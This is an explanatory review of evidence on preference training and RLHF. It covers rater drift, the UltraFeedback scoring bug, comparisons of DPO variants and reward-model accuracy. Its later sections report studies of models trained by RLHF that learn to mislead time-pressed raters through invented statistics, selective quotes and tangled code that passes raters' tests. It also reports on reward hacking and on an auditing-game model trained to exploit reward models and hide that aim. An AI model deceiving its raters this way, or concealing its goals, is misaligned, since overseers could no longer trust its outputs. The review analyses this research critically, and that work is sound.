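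The share also rose by 1.90 points a month among returning voters, whom the researchers tracked through a code derived from their network address, so a change in who was voting does not explain the trend. Harder prompts are a more plausible alternative explanation. The trend remained after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, but the data did not include the prompts themselves, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

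Comparisons between models were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, although "both are bad" votes kept rising. How an analyst counts those votes can still create a small apparent change. If A wins 60% of decisive votes and the analyst counts "both are bad" as a tie, a rise in those votes from 15.5% to 23.3% lowers A's win rate from 58.5% to 57.7%, with no change in which model people prefer.

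The risk is larger for datasets that record whether a response is acceptable, because a label from 2023 may reflect a lower standard than one from 2024. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using unchanged models as a reference. When they estimated how harsh the voting was each month from other models' votes and subtracted that estimate, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. OpenAI's summarisation team had used a similar check, repeatedly asking raters to compare the same two sources.

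### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

UltraFeedback is a widely used preference dataset with more than 60,000 prompts. Its labels come from GPT-4, which rated responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score.

In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes tools for checking training data, sorted the responses in UltraFeedback by overall score and read some of the highest. Many had a score of 10 but a critique that called them useless or wrong. dvsrepo's bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023), explains that responses with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high scores such as 10. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, roughly 3% of the dataset.

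Wu later wrote that correcting this bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. According to Argilla, however, the company had stopped using the overall score before it repaired the faulty scores, and averaged GPT-4's four separate ratings instead. This switch changed the preferred response in about 50% of examples. The bug affected far fewer, so most of the changes came from the new aggregation rule rather than the correction.

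#### Models trained on the faulty scores

Hugging Face trained its chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta using the faulty overall scores. Argilla also lists Tülu, from the Allen Institute for AI, among the models trained on UltraFeedback, but does not say which scores Tülu's developers used.

Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* reports that Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr, and had a win rate of 91.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 90.6%. AlpacaEval has about 800 prompts, so chance could easily produce the AlpacaEval difference. Changing half the preferences barely affected the scores, so nobody could have found the bug from Zephyr's results. Either many of the changed pairs were nearly tied, or the benchmarks were too coarse to detect the effect.

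Ivison and colleagues compared the two scoring methods on a version of the dataset that Argilla had cleaned. Their model averaged 60.3 across 11 benchmarks when trained on the overall scores and 61.0 when trained on the averaged ratings. That 0.7-point difference is as large as the average gain they reported for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, over DPO, so how researchers combine ratings can matter as much as which training method they use.

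Wu's experiment with swapped labels helps explain why such errors go unnoticed. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to make most developers suspicious. Swapping labels on the clearest 30% of pairs did far less damage than swapping them on the closest 30%. This may partly explain why Zephyr performed well despite the UltraFeedback bug, which mostly promoted very bad responses and so should have affected mainly clear pairs.

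#### Errors that remained

While fixing the faulty scores, Argilla missed that UltraFeedback included prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that the company then used to test Notus. Researchers at the Allen Institute pointed this out, and Argilla warned that the TruthfulQA results for both Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. The automated search for faulty scores also made mistakes. It used a program that classified critiques as positive or negative, and the program gave a 99% positive rating to a critique that opened with a statement that the response had not followed the instruction.

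Some disagreement over the labels may not be error. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that a separately trained reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's preferences, and that removing the other pairs improved the models trained on the data. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 re-scoring of 500 examples, is based on the fact that a single label has to favour one response even when the more helpful answer is the less safe one. Even if every faulty score were fixed, someone would still have to decide whether to prefer the more helpful response or the safer one.

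## Retraining models to check reported gains

Changing half of UltraFeedback's preferences barely affected the benchmark scores of the models trained on them. A gain of a point or two on such a benchmark may therefore have little to do with the reported data or method. Researchers can check by retraining the models with new seeds, at other sizes, and with equal effort in tuning each method. Most of these checks reuse old human choices or use labels from AI judges, so they test the training methods and not the raters.

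### Gains over models without preference training

The best-supported gain is over models with no preference training. For example, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and the result held with a second group of raters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the method also reduced toxic responses and hallucinations (confident false statements). Some of InstructGPT's lead came from the first step of its training, in which it learned to imitate human-written answers.

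Later experiments separate the two steps. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) started from a version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that had learned only by imitation. That model averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks, and the version trained further with DPO averaged 60.3. Nine versions trained with PPO, each using a different but well-matched reward model, averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The team reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which raises the PPO averages a little, but luck can't easily explain a gain of about 6 points across ten models and two algorithms.

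### What a DPO variant changes

Gains of one preference method over another are much smaller. Many of these claims concern variants of DPO, which trains the language model to lower this penalty for each pair of responses:

$$\text{penalty} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model being trained gives a response probability π, and a frozen copy made before training gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)) is the Bradley-Terry curve, so β times the log ratio replaces a reward model's score.

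At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 1.39. With β at 0.1, the formula then predicts that raters pick the chosen response 53% of the time, and the penalty falls only to 0.63. With β at 1, the prediction would be 80% and the penalty 0.22. With a small β, the model therefore has to move further from its starting point before the penalty gets low.

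Each variant changes part of this formula. IPO replaces the curve with the squared distance between the bracket and a target, 1/(2β), so training doesn't push the gap past the target. SimPO drops the frozen copy, averages the log probability over the words of each response so that length matters less, and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a margin, γ. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs.

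New variants keep appearing with reported gains. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports a 12% relative gain in win rate over an earlier variant, AlphaDPO, on one model, which could mean an increase from 25% to 28%. On another model, it reports a slightly lower win rate than AlphaDPO's.

### Twenty variants under the same conditions

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 versions of DPO, including the original, using the same code, data and starting model. The model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B). Li trained each version with five seeds and tested it on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The table shows some of the results.

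| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | -8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | -11.5 | below 0.0001 |

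Nineteen tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive if all the methods were equally good. Li therefore divided 5% by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO by that standard, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li compares this result with a 2018 study by Lucic and colleagues, who found that most variants of an image-generating method did no better than the original under equal conditions.

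The correction is reasonable, but it further reduces the power of a small study. With a standard deviation of about 2 points and five seeds per method, a variant would have to be about 7 points better than DPO to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold. Li states that the design had 80% power to detect differences of 1 point, but given the spread in the table, a true difference of that size would reach even the uncorrected 5% level only about 10% of the time. ORPO's gain has an uncorrected 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so the data are compatible with a useful improvement. The study rules out very large gains from most variants, but not the gains of 2 or 3 points that many method papers report.

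More seeds would have been affordable. Detecting a 1-point difference at the uncorrected significance level, with a standard deviation of 2 points, takes about 63 runs of each method. Li's DPO runs at this size took 20 minutes on one processor that cost about $3 an hour, so 63 runs would cost about $63. All of Li's roughly 240 runs, including the evaluations, cost about $705.

#### The runs that ignored their seeds

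Li also found a bug after the experiments. The seed was supposed to change the order of the training examples, but the code never passed it to the part that sets the order, so imitation training and the preference methods used the same order every time, at every model size. SGRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new answers during training, did vary between seeds.

In the comparison of 20 variants, 12 finished training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds. Yet the results table gives every variant a spread in accuracy of at least 0.6 points, and Li doesn't explain how runs with identical losses got different scores. Elsewhere, the paper gives DPO's accuracy at this size as exactly 51.18% for three seeds, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 49.8% and a standard deviation of 2.3. The p-values for the affected variants may therefore not measure what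 they are supposed to.

After fixing the bug, Li retrained only four of the 20 variants at 1.5B (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO), plus a model trained by imitation, with three seeds each. Li did a few more reruns at 3B and none at 7B. At 3B, only DPO had two seeds, and their results differed by 4 points.

The corrected runs count against the headline result. Every IPO run (52.5%, 52.2% and 52.0%) beat every DPO run (49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%). A t-test on these six runs gives a p-value of about 0.01. This overstates the evidence, because IPO is one of several methods that could have come out ahead, but IPO also led by 2.6 points in the original comparison. Li puts the effect of changing the loss at about 1 point, less than the 3.2-point gap between these two methods.

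#### Tuning and data

Li used each variant's published default settings instead of tuning them, reasoning that most practitioners do the same. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) found that DPO's results depend strongly on β and the learning rate (how far each update moves the model), and that developers need to tune both for their own model, data and test. A method can therefore lose a comparison because its settings don't suit the experiment.

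SimPO may be an example. Li set its β to 0.1 and its margin to 0.5. The formula then predicts an even chance that raters pick the chosen response only when the bracketed difference reaches 5, which requires the average word of the chosen response to be about 150 times as probable as the average word of the rejected one. SimPO's 11-point deficit is far too large to be chance, but it may result more from these settings than from the method.

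The experiment used preference pairs drawn from the model's own attempts at mathematics problems, and the test had right answers. No human raters were involved, so a variant designed to handle disagreement between raters would have had little opportunity to help. At 1.5B parameters, imitating correct solutions raised accuracy from 31.2% to 54.4%, while DPO raised it to 49.1%. DPO's large gain over the starting model is therefore not evidence that the preferences were what helped.

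### Rankings that change with model size

Li's other main finding is that the ranking of methods reverses between 1.5B and 7B. The table gives GSM8K accuracy under the strict scoring rule, which requires the answer in a set format. For 7B, it also gives accuracy under the more flexible rule.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
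| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict scoring, nine of the ten pairs of methods swap places, and SimPO goes from last to first. Under flexible scoring, six pairs swap and SimPO ranks fourth of five. Much of SimPO's rise therefore comes from how the model trained with it formats answers, as Li acknowledges. At 3B, formatting outweighed everything else, with the untrained model scoring 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring.

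DPO's lead over imitation at 7B is better supported. It holds under both rules, and with 1,319 problems, the 4.7-point difference is about three times its standard error. But that standard error accounts only for the choice of problems, not variation between training runs, and because of the seed bug, each 7B figure amounts to a single run. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO could come from the choice of problems alone.

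Li also changed the training method at 7B, from updating all the weights to using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The two methods gave similar results at 3B, which is some evidence that LoRA did not cause the reversal. However, Li used the same learning rate throughout, and at 7B imitation raised accuracy by only 0.6 points over the starting model. Perhaps a 7B model has little left to learn from imitation, or perhaps the learning rate was too low for it.

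The rankings also changed on MATH, a harder test, where SimPO moved up to second place and SGRPO fell from first to fourth. This change is almost certainly noise, because all five methods Li tested scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, and with 5,000 problems each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

### Equal tuning for every method

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google (2025) compared 17 algorithms in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, giving each the same amount of tuning. They consulted each algorithm's inventors, chose three settings to tune, and tried three values of each. The study took more than 3,500 training runs, all with a 2B version of Google's Gemma. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and responding to prompts from Anthropic's human feedback data.

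The best group contained IPO, DPO, GRPO (the family that includes SGRPO), the much older REINFORCE, and best-of-N cloning, in which the model learns to imitate the best of several of its own responses. PPO was not in this group, although Ivison and colleagues had found it slightly better than DPO. DPO's high ranking agrees with Li's result that it is hard to beat, and IPO's fits Li's corrected runs.

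The evidence for any finer ranking is thin. To calculate win rates, the team had a larger Gemma model compare each trained model with its starting point on 200 prompts. They chose 200 to get 80% power, which is about right for detecting a true win rate of 60%. But they also estimated that this AI judge was right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, a true win rate of 60% will look like 54%:

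$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

The chance of detecting that difference with 200 prompts is about 20%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,200 prompts. Two good algorithms could easily swap ranks if the comparison were repeated.

Equal tuning also doesn't guarantee that each method had its best settings. The best runs mostly used the lowest learning rate tested, so even lower rates might have worked better. The study used only one model size, so its results can't show whether the ranking changes with scale.

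Some changes to DPO do appear to produce large gains. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) tested altered versions of DPO on AlpacaEval. On a 1.7B model, their win rates were 84% to 88%, compared with 72% for ordinary DPO. On an 8B model, they were 70% to 78%, compared with 67%. The DPO baseline was tuned on separate prompts, and the gap of at least 11 points on the 1.7B model is too large to be explained by the choice of about 800 test prompts. But AlpacaEval's AI judge can favor longer answers, so this result should be repeated with human raters before it is treated as a counterexample to Li's.

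### Choosing pairs at random

Another way to improve preference training is to choose which pairs of responses to label. Human labels are expensive, so a method that picks the most informative pairs could save money. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared such a method with random choice. They used online DPO, in which the model writes new responses throughout training and a judge labels pairs of them. The method first picked the prompts where the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs whose implicit scores from the model differed most.

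Choosing training pairs at random gave a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and AI judge. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, a 7B model trained on random pairs beat its starting point 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for one trained on actively chosen pairs. Active selection also took 20 times as long per training cycle.

The exceptions involve training runs that collapsed. In one harmlessness test, random choice lowered a 2B model's average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across three seeds. One collapsed run and two normal ones would produce figures like these. The active method had no such loss in that test, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may make fragile training more stable. But average scores fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three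 with the active method. With three seeds each, these are too few collapses to establish a difference between the methods.

In one of the collapsed runs, the model gradually stopped answering. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the AI judge still preferred the model to the version it started from more than 70% of the time. Human raters would have noticed the empty responses at once. A win rate from the same judge that supplied the training labels is therefore poor evidence of a gain unless someone also reads the responses or runs other tests.

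The negative result covers one active method, models of up to 7B parameters and labels that were cheap to produce. If paid experts supplied the labels, a method that needed half as many could be worth 20 times the computing time. In these experiments, though, both methods had the same number of labels, and active selection brought no consistent benefit.

### Reward model accuracy and training results

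Papers on reward models usually report accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. Developers use reward models to train better language models, and researchers have tested how well accuracy predicts that improvement.

RewardBench 2 measures reward models' accuracy on 1,865 prompts, most of which have one good response and three bad ones. The good responses are better by design, for example because they contain no factual error, so the benchmark doesn't depend on raters' tastes. Malik and colleagues first checked whether its scores predict how well a reward model does at best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt. Benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses.

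The team then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 with PPO. The table groups the results by how well each reward model matched the language model.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | After PPO | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good scores, built from Tulu and trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Poor scores, otherwise similar | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
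| Built from Tulu but trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built from a different model, Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The benchmark can screen out very bad reward models, which give bad results. Among the nine good, well-matched reward models, however, higher benchmark scores did not lead to better language models. The reward model that scored 55.6 produced the best language model, and the correlation within the group was about -0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models. The three reward models with the highest scores were the best at picking responses, but the language models trained with them hardly improved on the starting average of 54.1.

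The mismatch effect appeared in all five mismatched models and persisted when the team changed a training setting for those built from Llama. The effect is larger than the spread among the well-matched models, so it is probably real, at least for Tulu. A 5-point gain on a reward model benchmark is therefore good evidence of better selection but little evidence of better training.

#### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

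*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks responses. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because it compares the scores of responses that the language model itself writes. If those scores are nearly equal, the training algorithm has almost no signal to learn from.

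They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the language model's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to:

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If one reward model scores three equally likely responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, both rank the responses in the same order, but the second model's scores have 1,600 times the variance. The minimum time needed to train a language model with the first is therefore about 12 times as long, other things being equal. Multiplying every score by 40 would fix this example, but not a reward model that also gives extreme scores to responses the language model almost never writes, because those scores set the overall scale.

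To test the theory, the team put all reward models on a common scale and trained a 2.8B language model with each, three times. One reward model that ranked every pair correctly but had low variance raised the true reward more slowly than reward models that were right on only about 60% to 66% of the language model's own responses. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at -0.28 with accuracy on those responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy does not establish a general rule.

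Accuracy still mattered, since a measure combining variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, at 0.94. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and training with it raised its scores a lot without a matching rise in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between language models, as the theory predicts.

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding of a strong correlation for selection and a weak one for PPO. It may also explain the mismatch effect, but nobody measured reward variance in those runs. The "true reward" in these experiments was another reward model, so the experiments concern how training works rather than what raters would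 think of the results.

### Label errors that accuracy hardly registers

Accuracy is also a crude measure of a reward model's training data. In the experiment with randomly swapped labels, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels had not been swapped. Wu trained an 86-million-parameter model with five seeds and a 2-billion-parameter model with three.

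| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, smaller model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Wu also measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this margin for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one.

A reward model's margin should shrink when its training labels become noisier. Suppose raters would pick response A 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Swapping 16.3% of the labels reduces that rate to 77%, for which the correct gap is 1.2. A reward model that halves its margin is therefore fitting the noisier data accurately. It still ranks A first, so its accuracy need not fall. However, the loss of accuracy is not always negligible. A fall of 4.5 points is about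 a quarter of the smaller model's lead over guessing.

To see whether the damage carried over to the responses users would get, Wu used the corrupted reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the selections with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50% corruption. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew, so a developer who checked only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, where smaller margins might slow training as Razin and colleagues describe.

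These swaps were artificial, and Wu's separate experiment on choice blindness doesn't show that real datasets contain this many errors. But a reward model's 1-point lead over a rival is about as large as the smaller model's drop when a tenth of its labels were wrong. Someone who compares two datasets by training one reward model on each and measuring its accuracy could miss errors on that scale. Wu reliably detected even 10% corruption by comparing the predictions of five models trained on each version of the data, but this requires a version known to be clean.

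## Alignment claims tested more than once: misleading answers and debate

Most of the retraining studies measured gains with benchmarks or AI judges, which cannot settle claims about what people will believe after reading a model's answer. Researchers have tested two prominent alignment claims of this kind more than once. One is that RLHF teaches language models to mislead people. The other is that people can judge answers they cannot check if two experts, human or AI, debate those answers in front of them.

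Both lines of work use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. People with unlimited reading time established the correct answers, so researchers can count how often a hurried or uninformed rater answers incorrectly. In these experiments each question had only two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

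A rater in a hurry may accept an answer because it looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, argued that a reward model trained on such choices will reward answers that look right, so RLHF could make a language model more persuasive without making it more accurate. In earlier studies of deceptive models, researchers had designed the training or the prompts to produce deception. Wen and colleagues asked whether deception also appears under "a standard RLHF pipeline".

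On the QuALITY questions, their model picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. Raters saw the argument and the text, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so raters could check only parts of them. In the other task, from the APPS benchmark, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

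The team hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task and kept 35 after a practice round. For programming they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. They dropped readers who had very low accuracy or agreed with the model blindly, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than average. For each task, raters judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

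For the reading task, the team trained the model against two reward models in separate runs. One was a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the other was a task-specific one trained on judgments of QuALITY answers that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for the debate experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For programming, the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

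| Task and reward | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong decisions by raters, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. False approval, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, rose by 24.1 points in the first run and 18.3 points in programming. Both figures appear in the paper's abstract. Raters judged the reading answers less accurately than chance after the model received task-specific training.

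The team calculated false approval only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per task. If the ratings are independent, the three rises in false approval are 2.7 to 3.5 times their standard errors. Comparing each rater's error rate before and after training gives p-values of 0.003 for both reading runs but 0.049 for programming, which had only ten raters. Raters spent as long on outputs from after training as on outputs from before it, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

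Raters' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. The trained reading model invented statistics or quoted selectively, and it argued consistently for one answer, while the earlier version sometimes switched sides halfway. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program was also wrong but passed 58.3%, and its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

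### What happened when others ran the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reran this study's code for the reading task with the general reward model, as a first step toward extending the study. Reward again rose during training while accuracy slipped. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model released by the original team already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

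The cause was probably that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it rated the information insufficient in 86% to 88% of cases. GPT-4o may have misread some stories, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so the true figure is unlikely to be much lower. The reward model received no story at all, so it could respond to how an argument sounded but could not check the argument against the text.

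Even a careful reader of the original paper could hardly have noticed either problem. An appendix lists the inputs to the reward model and the language model, and neither list includes a story, although the language model was given part of one.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story. They switched to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2, which the original team had trained, can take in only 4,096 tokens. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. (Their training curves show a rise from 36% to 70%, probably starting below chance because some responses were unfinished.) In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which means that model was guessing between the two options both before and after RLHF.

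#### What the repair leaves open

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had disappeared even without the full stories. Either the new model or the new prompts must have removed it, but the researchers didn't test which. This result contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Restoring the stories clearly did let the model learn to answer correctly, though, which is enough to undermine the original reading experiment as a test of ordinary RLHF.

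They retrained only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model also lacked the story, so the same objection applies to it, but nobody has checked what happens when this is fixed. In the programming setting, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code that is hard to read. Nobody has tested the effect of those limits either. Because the stories were long, each training run took about three days on eight processors.

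The largest gap is that no new raters took part. Accuracy measures how often the model is wrong, but the claim about misleading people concerns how convincing its errors are. If training made the repaired model's errors as convincing as the original's, raters would approve 70% of them instead of 47%. With accuracy up from 49% to 72%, approved errors would fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%. Users would be slightly better off, and Wen and colleagues would still be right that RLHF makes errors harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. Their argument makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

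#### The original team's reply

The original team replied that the reward model's flaws were deliberate. They had wanted to simulate raters who have no time to check a long text, and earlier debate experiments had also withheld the text from raters. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have this problem. They considered the misleading behaviour unintended because they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

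The reply is partly convincing about the task-specific reward model, because the people whose judgments it learned from had not read the stories either. However, those people saw quotations that software had checked against the text, and most of them heard from an opponent or could question the expert. The reply is less convincing about the shortened stories. A rater's lack of time does not justify hiding the story from the language model, which can then do little but guess and make the guess sound good. A company might make the same mistake, but the paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not discuss the cuts.

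Wen and colleagues had themselves run a control that rewarded the model for correct outputs instead of convincing ones. Correctness rose, and raters approved wrong outputs far less often than after ordinary training. This fits the critics' account, since the problem mostly disappeared once the reward depended on correctness.

No one disputes the ratings, in which 35 people with three minutes per question approved more wrong answers from the trained models. The reading experiment therefore shows that RLHF can produce convincing errors when neither the language model nor the reward model has the facts, but it no longer supports the broader claim that standard RLHF has this effect. The programming result is better evidence for that claim because the model saw most of the problems in full, though it depends on ten students and a p-value just under 0.05. Chandna and colleagues agree that the general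 risk is real and write that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

#### A rebuilt model without a new contest

In Anthropic's auditing game, four human teams investigated a model that the company's researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 and released it. Two prompting methods that had exposed the original in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts almost never worked on the new one. The researchers did not repeat the investigation with human teams, so their replication provides no further evidence of how well such teams can uncover a hidden aim.

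### Debate as help for raters

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. The proposal depends on the assumption that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. If so, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, and the person can learn an answer they couldn't work out alone.

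Experimenters create this gap in knowledge artificially, by giving the debaters a story that the rater has not read. Three experiments with human raters did this using QuALITY:

- Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, found no benefit.
- Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found a benefit when the debaters were people but not when they were AI models.
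- Khan and colleagues found a benefit with AI debaters.

| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Hired writers | Mostly student debaters | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Raters | 16, the better half of 32 | From the same 19 people who debated | 21 of 30 recruits |
| Access to the story | Up to five minutes | Only what debaters quoted | Only what debaters quoted |
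| Length of debate | One argument and one counter-argument for each side | Until the rater stopped it | Three rounds |
| Comparison condition | Story and excerpts, no arguments | One expert, with a 50% chance of arguing for the right answer | One expert, with a 50% chance of arguing for the right answer |
| Correct with debate | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| Correct in comparison | 75% | 74% | 78% |

#### No benefit in 2022

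In an earlier experiment, Parrish's team showed raters a single argument for each answer, which did not help them. Critics could object that a debate needs an exchange, so Parrish and colleagues paid writers to rebut each argument. Writers earned a bonus if the rater chose their side, and a larger one if that side was wrong. Raters could decline to answer.

The rebuttals made almost no difference. Raters were correct on 72.8% of questions after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals, compared with 74.8% for raters who saw no arguments. When the team changed the incentives to encourage raters to answer only if they were at least 75% sure, raters were wrong on about 13% of questions with or without arguments. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

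This was a demanding test of debate because the comparison group could read the story for up to five minutes and also saw the excerpts that the writers had chosen as evidence. The team's earlier experiment had found that such excerpts help. The result shows that arguments added nothing useful to well-chosen evidence, but debate might still help someone who would otherwise have no evidence.

#### A benefit with human debaters

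Michael and colleagues did not give raters the story. Debaters could quote short passages from it, which the software marked as genuine, and raters could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most participants were on New York University's debate team, and six were on the research team.

For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which a rater questions a single expert who is assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. They intended this as a worst-case version of RLHF, where a rater deals with one model that may be optimized to sound right. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled raters 40% of the time.

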